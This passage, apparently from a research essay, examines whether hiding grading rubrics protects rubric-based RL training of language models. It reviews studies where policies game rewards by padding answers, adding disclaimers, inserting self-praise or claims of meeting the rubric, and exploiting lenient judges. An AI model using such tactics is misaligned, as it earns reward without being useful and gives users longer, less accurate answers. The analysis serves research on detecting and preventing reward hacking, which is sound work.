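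Coding mostly avoids the other half of the dilemma, though, because an agent that works out a fair requirement still has to write code that satisfies it. The dilemma is serious for rubrics to the extent that an answer can meet a criterion just by naming something.

### Guessing a criterion is not the same as meeting it

Suppose a policy guesses that the rubric for the warfarin question includes "gives the correct dose of paracetamol". The policy then has a reason to state a dose, but it may still not know which dose is correct. A policy may therefore be able to predict what a criterion is about without being able to meet it, so the third premise is true in a weaker sense than the argument needs.

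*ExpertLongBench* shows how large the difference can be. A lawyer would expect a case summary to include the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy sought. The correct entries are in court documents that average about 114,000 tokens per case. Across the benchmark's 11 tasks, the models' answers addressed more than 67% of the required items, whether correctly or not. The best model's average F1 score, which compares the content of each item with an expert's reference text, was 26.8%. For one task, reports on companies' environmental and social performance, higher coverage was associated with lower quality. Ruan and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models would probably do much better.

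A judge with no reference text may be easier to satisfy. *MetaRubric* reports a deletion test on 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 removed all the information or actions needed to meet a particular criterion and left the generic statements in place. The judge GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points, and GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges awarded 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The required content made some difference, but with judges like these, a policy that guesses that a criterion is "gives the correct dose" can often get the point by discussing dosing in general.

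*MetaRubric* also makes guessing insufficient by pairing each training prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as a patient's age changing from 40 to 60. The judge scores each answer only against the rubric for its version of the prompt. The copy of the warfarin question might say that the father takes no regular medicines. A warning about warfarin and bleeding would then be out of place, and the rubric might reward offering ibuprofen as an option. A stock answer about headaches cannot do well on both versions, so the policy has to use the fact that changed.

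An answer could still hedge by saying what to do if he takes a blood thinner and what to do if he doesn't. Paired prompts therefore work best with a penalty for irrelevance, and *MetaRubric* uses both. It beat ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons across models and benchmarks, though each configuration had only one training run. But it also changed the judging, the weights and the wording of the criteria, and every version in the ablation experiments kept the paired prompts, so we can't tell how much the pairing contributed.

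The developer may also want the policy to guess the criteria. A person who asks about warfarin needs a warning about bleeding, and a developer who writes a criterion for that warning hopes the policy will anticipate it in every similar conversation. A policy that can predict what doctors expect and supply it correctly has learned something useful about medicine. Secrecy's limited value is a problem only when the predicted content earns points without helping the reader.

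### What a guess buys, by type of criterion

The fourth premise, that hiding a criterion keeps little information from the policy, holds better for some kinds of criteria than for others. The examples below are again invented for the warfarin question.

| Type | Example | What a correct guess buys | What hiding the text achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Mentions that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin | Usually the whole point | Little |
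| Disclaimer | Suggests checking with a pharmacist | The whole point, on almost any medical question | Almost nothing |
| Case-specific fact | Gives a maximum daily dose that suits this patient | A reason to give a dose, but not the number | Keeps the number from the policy, if the criterion states it |
| Central decision | Chooses paracetamol over ibuprofen | Awareness that the answer must choose | Keeps the right choice from the policy, if it does not already know it |
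| Thing to avoid | Does not recommend aspirin | A reason to leave aspirin out | Makes it risky to avoid only the listed errors |

Case-specific facts are the part of a rubric most like a hidden test input. A policy shown the criterion "no more than 3 grams a day" would copy the figure without working out whether it suits the patient. If the criterion is hidden, the policy has to derive the figure from the case and from medical knowledge.

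*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured some of these effects by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the usual summed reward changed. A paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. A useful guess therefore has to be fairly specific. For example, mentioning ibuprofen might earn some reward, while saying that drug interactions matter would probably earn none. The guide to rubric quality describes the same weakness in criteria that reward an answer for mentioning a term rather than for being correct about it.

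The gain from merely naming an item also depends on the field. Science criteria often require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy from the conservation of energy and momentum, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the science reward unchanged. In medicine, naming an item raised the reward 32% as much as adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required. The share was 13% in dialogue, and naming produced no detectable gain in writing or science. This evidence suggests that the argument against secrecy applies more strongly to medical rubrics than to scientific ones. But adding the unrequired material raised the reward in every field, by between 10.8 points (science) and 22.7 points (medicine). A policy without access to the rubric can therefore increase its reward by writing more, even in fields where naming items produces no detectable gain.

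The size of the reward for an answer's central decision matters more than whether the criterion is secret. Deleting the key recommendation from a clinical answer lowered the summed reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a paraphrase. The reward therefore gives a policy little incentive to get such a decision right, whether the criterion is hidden or visible.

Secrecy is most useful for criteria that penalize errors. A policy that could read a list of forbidden medical tests and drugs might avoid only those. If it cannot read the list, it has to avoid anything the patient's case does not justify, which is how Bentham intended an unseen exam to work. This does not make the answer longer, because guarding against every error the rubric might penalize mostly means leaving things out, whereas covering every point it might reward means adding text. An overcautious policy could recommend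 nothing, so the rubric still has to reward making the decision.

Hiding a penalty can help only if the rubric contains one. Adding a needless high-risk test to the clinical answers changed the summed reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion penalized it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore ends each group of criteria with a failure clause, which cancels the credit for the whole group if the answer meets a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses in the reward, adding the needless test lowered it by 5.8 points. Ordinary rubrics have fewer such penalties to hide because, as Mahmoud and colleagues observe, they reward coverage more directly than they penalize padding and error.

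## How much of an unseen rubric a policy can predict

Researchers studying how well models can guess unseen criteria have measured three different abilities. The first is naming the criteria, as if the model were writing the rubric. The second is meeting them in an answer without having read them. The third is writing much as the model would have with the rubric in its prompt. A model that is poor at naming criteria may still meet many of them, because a good answer often meets a rubric's requirements without anyone listing them first.

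### Naming the criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 comparisons, each with a prompt, a better answer, a worse answer and a human-written rubric. Annotators wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers, so a careful reader could in principle derive every criterion from the prompt. Most rubrics have four to six items. Zhang and colleagues also used five automatic methods to generate rubrics for the same prompts, and measured recall, the share of human criteria each method recovered.

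The best method recovered 53.8% of the human rubric, with help from high-level criteria that people had chosen. The other four methods recovered between 26.3% and 47.5%. Writing longer lists did not solve the problem. One method wrote about 15 criteria per prompt, and 73% of them matched nothing in the human rubric.

These figures probably understate how much a policy could predict. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one. A model that writes "warns about drug interactions" when the human criterion is "warns against ibuprofen" gets no credit, but it may well mention ibuprofen when it answers the question. The benchmark is also weighted towards difficult cases, such as prompts with unstated requirements and comparisons in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted.

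Some criteria that models missed require an answer not to do what the prompt literally asks. One prompt asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic and define a smaller task, while the generated rubric requires particular software libraries. Another prompt asks what savings of 120,000 will be worth after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the generated one checks the arithmetic for an assumed rate.

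Such omissions matter most for safety. Judges using generated rubrics picked the better answer in only 25% to 39% of the safety comparisons, which is worse than chance, compared with 89% to 95% when they used the human rubrics. A model that leaves refusal out of a rubric might still refuse the request itself, so this is weaker evidence about how a policy would behave.

Stronger models had the same difficulty. Across all the comparisons, GPT-5.1 was right 54.6% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.9% with the human ones. Gemini 3 Pro was right 60.4% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.5% with the human ones.

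Results are similar for rubrics written by physicians. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. The model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria without examples and 41% after reading the rubrics for 20 similar conversations. These rates depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Under a looser threshold, the model with examples missed only 2.4%. The improvement from reading related rubrics is therefore more informative than either rate.

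In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Given no examples, the model wrote criteria that reward immediate transfer, a list of danger signs and clear steps for arranging transport. These overlap with the physicians' most heavily weighted criteria. But the model wrote nothing equivalent to several of the physicians' more specific criteria, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first or massaging the uterus after heavy bleeding. It also didn't penalise recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. A policy that expected the same criteria as the model would give sound general advice but miss many of the details.

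Current frontier models can produce much more complete lists. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote criteria for legal due diligence, the checking of contracts and records before a deal. It searched the instructions and source documents in five ways. On four held-out tasks with 58 to 73 expert criteria each, its full list covered 87.6% of the expert criteria. Choosing the right 60 criteria per task from that list would have kept the full 87.6%, but an automatic ranking that chose 60 without using the experts' rubric covered only 34.9%.

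The low figure reflects the ranking at least as much as the model. The ranking favoured criteria that closely resembled others on the list, so it tended to keep repetitions, and nobody asked GPT-5.6 Sol which 60 mattered most. The high figure may be too high, because GPT-5.6 Sol also decided which criteria matched, with no human check, and because Karkehabadi and colleagues had developed their method on the expert rubrics of 16 similar tasks. Still, the results suggest that a hedging answer, which tries to cover the whole list, could touch on most of the expert criteria, though a shorter answer would depend on picking the right ones.

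Naming a criterion is also much easier than supplying the value it requires. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared their own and existing rubric generators with expert rubrics on three financial research benchmarks. The existing generators named 47% to 95% of the expert criteria, ignoring expected values, but even the best of them matched both the criterion and its value for only 32.5% to 46.4%, depending on the benchmark.

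### Meeting criteria without seeing them

The most direct test of what secrecy withholds is to score the same model's answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference is the conditioning gap:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, R)}\,[s(y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[s(y)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $R$ the rubric, and $s(y)$ the rubric score of answer $y$. The gap also estimates how much hiding the rubric helps against one particular strategy, working through the list of criteria.

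Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, measured the gap for four small Qwen models on prompts from RubricHub, the large collection of machine-written rubrics. They separately trained the same models with GRPO in the usual way, with the rubric visible only to the judge. The medical results, in percent of the rubric's weight, were:

| Model | Untrained, rubric unseen | Untrained, rubric in prompt | Before rubric training | After rubric training |
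|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 19.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 25.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

The first two columns of scores are not directly comparable with the last two. GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly lenient judge, scored the first two on 4,000 training prompts, while the stricter GPT-5.4 scored the last two on 300 held-out prompts. The first and third columns both describe an untrained model that has not seen the rubric, yet they differ by 7 to 9 points. Subtracting 35.5 from 78.0, for example, would not measure the part of the rubric that training failed to teach.

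The changes within each pair of columns are more meaningful. Showing the rubric added 43 to 46 points, and ordinary training added 4.0 to 10.4. Across the four models, the gain from training was 9% to 23% of the gain from showing the rubric, though this is only a rough guide because the prompts and judges differ. In science, showing the rubric added 31 to 35 points and training added 1.7 to 3.9.

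These results support part of the case against secrecy. Before any rubric training, the models earned between a quarter and a half of the medical points without seeing the criteria. But they earned far more when they could read the criteria, so the rubric contained much that models of this size did not supply unprompted.

Many criteria state the answer, so the gap comes only partly from failing to guess what the rubric would ask for. One RubricHub prompt asks about thyrotoxic periodic paralysis, attacks of muscle weakness linked to an overactive thyroid. Its rubric includes the facts that low potassium causes the weakness and that the condition mostly affects younger men. A model with this rubric in its prompt can copy facts it might not have produced otherwise. Qwen3-4B-Thinking went through the 30 criteria by number in its reasoning before it answered. On the medical prompts, 70% of its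 reasoning texts referred explicitly to the rubric, despite an instruction not to mention the criteria. Testing a version of the rubric that names each required item but omits the facts would show how much of the gap comes from missing facts and how much from failing to guess the criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried to teach the models to answer as if they had read the rubric. The policy writes an answer from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of the original model, with the rubric added to its prompt, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in that answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's. This is a form of distillation, and it needs no judge during training.

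On held-out medical prompts, distillation raised scores by 7.5 to 11.9 points, which Rezaei and colleagues put at about a fifth of the conditioning gap. In ordinary training, a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised Qwen-2.5-7B's best medical score during training only from 35.5 to 36.7. Most of the gap remained with both methods. One explanation is that much of each rubric is specific to its prompt and hard to infer. Another is that small models lack the medical knowledge to meet the criteria even if they can guess them.

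A policy can also meet more unseen criteria by making more claims, including false ones. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and check the medical claims in Qwen-2.5-7B's answers on HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training raised the average number of claims per answer from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%. After distillation, answers averaged 25.8 claims, and 35.1% of claims were false. These rates are approximate because GPT-5.4 checked the claims using only its own knowledge, but the difference between the methods is large.

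RubricHub's criteria are machine-written, and human criteria might be harder to anticipate. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Before training, they measured how much adding a rubric to the prompt changed Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions for an answer it had written without the rubric. The average divergence per token was 0.373 with the rubric and 0.212 with a reference answer in its place. If the model had already anticipated everything in the rubric, adding it should have changed the predictions little.

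Bablani and colleagues then trained three models with the rubrics, once through ordinary rewards and once through distillation from a copy that could read them. The HealthBench scores, on a scale with a maximum of 1, were:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary rubric rewards | Best distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.213 |

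Ordinary rewards produced only small gains, even though the same judge, GPT-4.1, supplied both the rewards and the final scores. This may reflect short training more than any difficulty in learning physicians' criteria from scores alone. The versions in the table come from step 50 of training, when the policy had processed only 1,600 prompts. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B for much longer on RubricHub's medical prompts, and its HealthBench score rose by 9.4 percentage points, though with a different judge.

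### Answering as if the rubric had been shown

The conditioning gap compares scores, so it depends on a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a related measure, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 evaluation prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy would find those answers with and without the rubric:

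$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\,\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{cond}}(o)\,\right]$$

In this formula, $o$ is an answer written with the rubric in view. $\ell_{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability of its tokens when the policy has the rubric, and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average when it has only the prompt. Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. Then $\Delta$ is −0.3, and each token is on average about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. The expected value of $\Delta$ is never above zero. A value near zero means the policy writes almost the same way with or without the rubric.

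Mahmoud and colleagues followed this measure through four training runs, one with a weak training judge and one with a strong one in both medicine and science. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference score from their panel of three leading models. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the proxy score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. With the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept moving towards zero until the last checkpoint.

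A developer could therefore stop training when $\Delta$ stops improving, without paying for a panel of expensive judges. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 training steps of the reference score's peak. This is useful but imprecise, since 100 steps is about a fifth of a medical run. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two measures that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly. The mid-training peaks with the weak judge are better evidence, because there the proxy score gave no sign that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that longer answers did not explain the pattern, and found it again in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

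$\Delta$ moves towards zero even on prompts outside the training set, which suggests that policies learn to write more as if they had read the rubric. It does not show which criteria they have learned to anticipate, or whether their answers are correct. A policy could move $\Delta$ towards zero by adopting the layout and disclaimers it would use if it had read the rubric. Because the measure uses the rubric as its standard, it also cannot detect faults in the rubric.

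### What repeated scoring gives away

A policy can infer hidden criteria from what it knew before training and learn more about them from the reward. In Rezaei and colleagues' ordinary training runs, the policy went through the prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt every time, so it received 80 scores per prompt against the same hidden rubric.

Those scores can reveal a criterion. In the warfarin example, answer C earned 0.20 more than answer A for advising urgent care, so anyone who knew the rubric had 20 points could infer that this advice was worth four points. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and GRPO has no step that infers criteria from scores. But if answers with the advice keep scoring higher than answers without it, the updates will make the advice more common, much as if the policy had read the criterion.

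This can happen only if the policy sometimes meets the criterion by chance. If each answer has a probability $p$ of doing so, the probability that at least one of $n$ answers will is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A point that appears in 1% of answers has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 answers, and a 55% chance over all 80. A point that appears in 0.1% of answers has about an 8% chance over all 80. The calculation assumes that answers are independent and $p$ stays fixed, although rewarding a mention would make later ones more likely. Even so, repeated scoring will easily reveal that a rubric rewards common advice, but seldom that it rewards an obscure detail.

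An all-or-nothing test reward reveals less than a rubric reward with partial credit. A program that counts 14 primes below 50 scores 0, which doesn't reveal that the answer is 15. Partial credit lets a policy discover a rubric's criteria one at a time.

Learning one prompt's rubric helps a policy on other prompts only if their rubrics have similar criteria. Rezaei and colleagues report training gains on held-out prompts, so memorizing the training rubrics cannot explain those gains, except on any prompts that nearly duplicate training prompts. The gains must come from what the rubrics have in common or from better medical answers. If policies also memorized individual rubrics, the gain under the same judge should be larger on the training prompts than on the held-out ones.

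The habits that rubrics share may be more important for a policy to learn. The medical runs involved about a million scored answers, all against rubrics from one collection. Dhole and Agichtein's comparison suggests that such habits are informative, since Qwen3-14B missed fewer of the physicians' criteria after reading the rubrics for similar conversations. A developer who draws all the rubrics from one source therefore gives the policy many chances to learn what its rubrics usually reward.

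How much feedback adds to prior knowledge depends on the field. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro passages that reviewers had commented on and asked it to predict the comments. A judge rated the predictions from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric and 4.93 with one that the model had inferred from earlier comments and refined over several rounds. On medical conversations, the score rose only from 6.62 to 7.31, because the model could already predict much of the comments' content. On a cybersecurity task, it rose from 1.18 to 7.43.

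Written comments give much more information than a single score, so a policy trained on scores would probably learn less. Language models also wrote the comments from existing rubrics in seven of the nine tasks, including these two. The contrast is still a reason for caution about medicine, the subject of many rubric-training experiments. In fields with more specialized conventions, a policy may start out knowing much less about what an expert wants and learn more of it from the reward.

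### What remains unknown about frontier models

The conditioning gap was measured on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the self-internalization gap on models with 7 to 32 billion. Frontier models are far more capable and may anticipate much more of a rubric. In the medical results above, Qwen3-8B-Thinking scored 15 points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B without seeing the rubric, but its conditioning gap was almost as large because its score with the rubric was also higher. The gap must eventually shrink as unseen scores rise, because a model that already earns 75% of the points without the rubric can gain at most another 25 percentage points from reading it. Those last points may depend on details that are especially hard to guess.

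RubricHub's rubrics add to the uncertainty because language models wrote them. A language model may predict such criteria more easily than human experts' criteria, so results from RubricHub could understate how well secrecy would work with experts' rubrics. But the rubrics also draw on reference answers, which can make them harder to guess.

Some human-written rubrics remain hard for frontier models to meet. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning tasks* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for five tasks, and a second clinician reviewed each one. Three frontier models earned average scores between 0.09 and 0.57 out of 1. The study kept only tasks on which the average was below 0.60, so the scores do not show how the models would do on typical medical questions. A model may also have missed a criterion because it failed to anticipate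 it or because it lacked the knowledge to meet it, and the scores do not show which. Scoring the same models again with the rubrics in their prompts would help separate the two explanations.

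## Reward hacking that needs no sight of the rubric

A policy that predicts little of a hidden rubric can still earn its points if the judge credits answers that fall short of the criteria. It can also meet the criteria but write a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems in policies that never saw a rubric during training.

### One training judge, three reference judges

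Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times with GRPO, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts from RubricHub. In each field, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in one run, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in the other. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same grading instructions as the two judges. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

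A rising reward can mix real improvement with credit that the judge should not have given. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had only just begun to earn. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and they calculated the exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint. $J_t$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If an answer newly earns a 5-point criterion and a 4-point criterion, and all three reference judges reject only the second, the rate is 4/9, or 44%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as valid if even one reference judge approves it.

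With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

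The rate can rise without any increase in false credit. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 points early in training and 60 later, with 39 wrongly credited each time. The rate rises from 39% to 65% only because real gains have slowed. HealthBench scores are better evidence that the answers got worse. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

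Some of the exploitation measured with the strong judge may be error by the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts' labels on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails. The unanimous panel scored 80.5 and the strong training judge 80.2, so the panel is not clearly right when the two disagree. The weak judge scored 76.3, only about four points lower, yet its exploitation rate in medicine ended at more than three times the strong judge's. The labelled answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against these judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, warns that a checker's accuracy before training is weak evidence of how it will perform during training.

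*MetaRubric* reports a similar divergence for Qwen3-8B trained on HealthBench. The training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

### Earning a point without meeting the criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented for the warfarin question.

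| Judge's error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | A warning about ibuprofen only |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Advises urgent care if the headache is sudden or severe | Advice to keep an eye on the headache |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Mentions that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | A remark that some painkillers interact with warfarin |

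The grading instructions told the judges to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part. Even so, the most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was to check one part and miss another. The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, in both fields and throughout training.

*MetaRubric* gives a real example of a judge giving credit for something an answer only implied. A patient who had received a stent asked how often to attend checkups and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

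Hiding a rubric's criteria protects the reward mainly by keeping the policy from learning which specific facts an answer needs. A lenient judge weakens this protection by awarding points to answers that lack those facts. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so the policy can learn to exploit the leniency without being told about it.

### Preferences that no criterion mentions

A judge may also reward things that aren't in the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric as training went on, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. A policy can write such claims without seeing any of the criteria.

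*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies can discover a judge's preferences from scores alone by planting preferences in the reward. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the combined score in eight runs covering four features and two datasets.

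In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the combined score kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin sooner when the feature had been more common in successful answers early in training, since rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bonus, possibly because it produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

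This kind of hacking could do serious damage. Training with the ordinary judge raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 for one feature is probably much larger than most real judges' preferences, so policies may take longer to find the real ones. Hiding the rubric doesn't protect against this hacking, because the preference is in the judge, not the rubric's text.

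### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A more accurate judge did not solve the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. The three reference models compared answers from the policy trained using the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

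The judges also rated each answer without the rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised average completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The same policy had improved on HealthBench, so its answers were covering more of what physicians asked for while becoming longer and less accurate.

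Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an even larger reversal in *Eat Your Precision*, where they trained the same model on RubricHub's medical prompts with a different judge. The trained policy's answers beat the untrained model's on only 3.1% of prompts, and their average length grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. One answer about allergies and coughing signs off with "Stay well!", starts again under a new heading, and covers the antihistamine cetirizine four times in all before it breaks off. The effect was smaller in science, where the trained policies won 38.6% of comparisons in Ryu and colleagues' study and 37.6% in Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong judge.

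These percentages depend on how the judges are instructed. Judges working without a rubric were told to emphasize factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, so their result does not test whether the wording caused the reversal. When they tried different instructions on policies trained with modified rewards, one policy's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They did not report results under the second set of instructions for the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so the reversal might be much smaller with other wording. Language models made all of these judgments, so comparisons by human readers would help.

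### Many rewards for inclusion, few penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves favour long answers. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and 1.1% fitted neither group. The table shows how often answers met each type of criterion before and after training with the strong judge.

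| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a disclaimer or safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
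| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Scores rose most for disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without seeing its rubric. Specific facts, which secrecy protects better, carried about half the weight, but their scores rose much less. Scores fell only for the type of criterion that requires restraint.

The imbalance is partly inherent in writing rubrics, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading, repetitive or subtly wrong. HealthBench's rubrics are somewhat more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on errors and unwanted content. The trained policy's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench's prompts and by 1.02 on RubricHub's. This fits the explanation, though the two collections differ in other ways.

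Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence linking the imbalance to worse answers is correlational, as they acknowledge, and comes from only one training run per setting. As training progressed, answers to the same prompt tended to be longer when they met more of the inclusion criteria (a correlation of 0.53). They also tended to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no such relationship, so the extra errors in these data seem to come mostly from making more claims. Rezaei and colleagues, in contrast, found that rubric training also raised the share of false claims.

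Ryu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the reward. Increasing the weight of penalty criteria raised the trained policy's win rate only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and its answers remained about 9,100 characters long. The researchers do not report how much they increased the weights, so a larger increase might have had a larger effect. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, gave a win rate of 4.3%.

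A different calculation worked much better. Ryu and colleagues divided each answer into units of about a sentence and had a model check whether each one was factually correct and contributed enough to meeting the rubric. The share of units that passed both checks is the answer's precision, $P$. They combined it with the ordinary rubric score, $R$, using the harmonic mean:

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

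If an answer earns 80% of the rubric's points but only a quarter of its sentences are useful and correct, its reward is about 0.38. Cutting the padding until half the sentences are useful and correct would raise the reward to about 0.62. The policy trained with this reward won 68.0% of its comparisons with the untrained model, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters. It scored 32.5% on the rubric, compared with 35.7% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward.

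The imbalance in weights is therefore probably only part of the cause. A criterion against padding can deduct at most a fixed number of points, and the answer can make up for them elsewhere because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also argues, the scores for each criterion are added together. Precision, by contrast, falls with every needless sentence. The 68.0% may overstate how well the method works, though, because its reward favours the accuracy and concision that the evaluation instructions emphasized.

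Rubrics can also omit what distinguishes an excellent answer from a good one. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from prompts alone. Scores based on these rubrics matched GPT-4.1's own preferences for 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as mismatches. When GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of very good answers, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%. A rubric's omissions may therefore matter more as the policy improves.

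Hiding the rubric does not fix these omissions. If no criterion penalizes repetition, the policy loses no reward by repeating itself, whether or not it can read the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a matching policy with the rubric in its prompt, so their results show that a great deal of hacking remained, but not how much hiding the rubric reduced it.

### Tests omit requirements too

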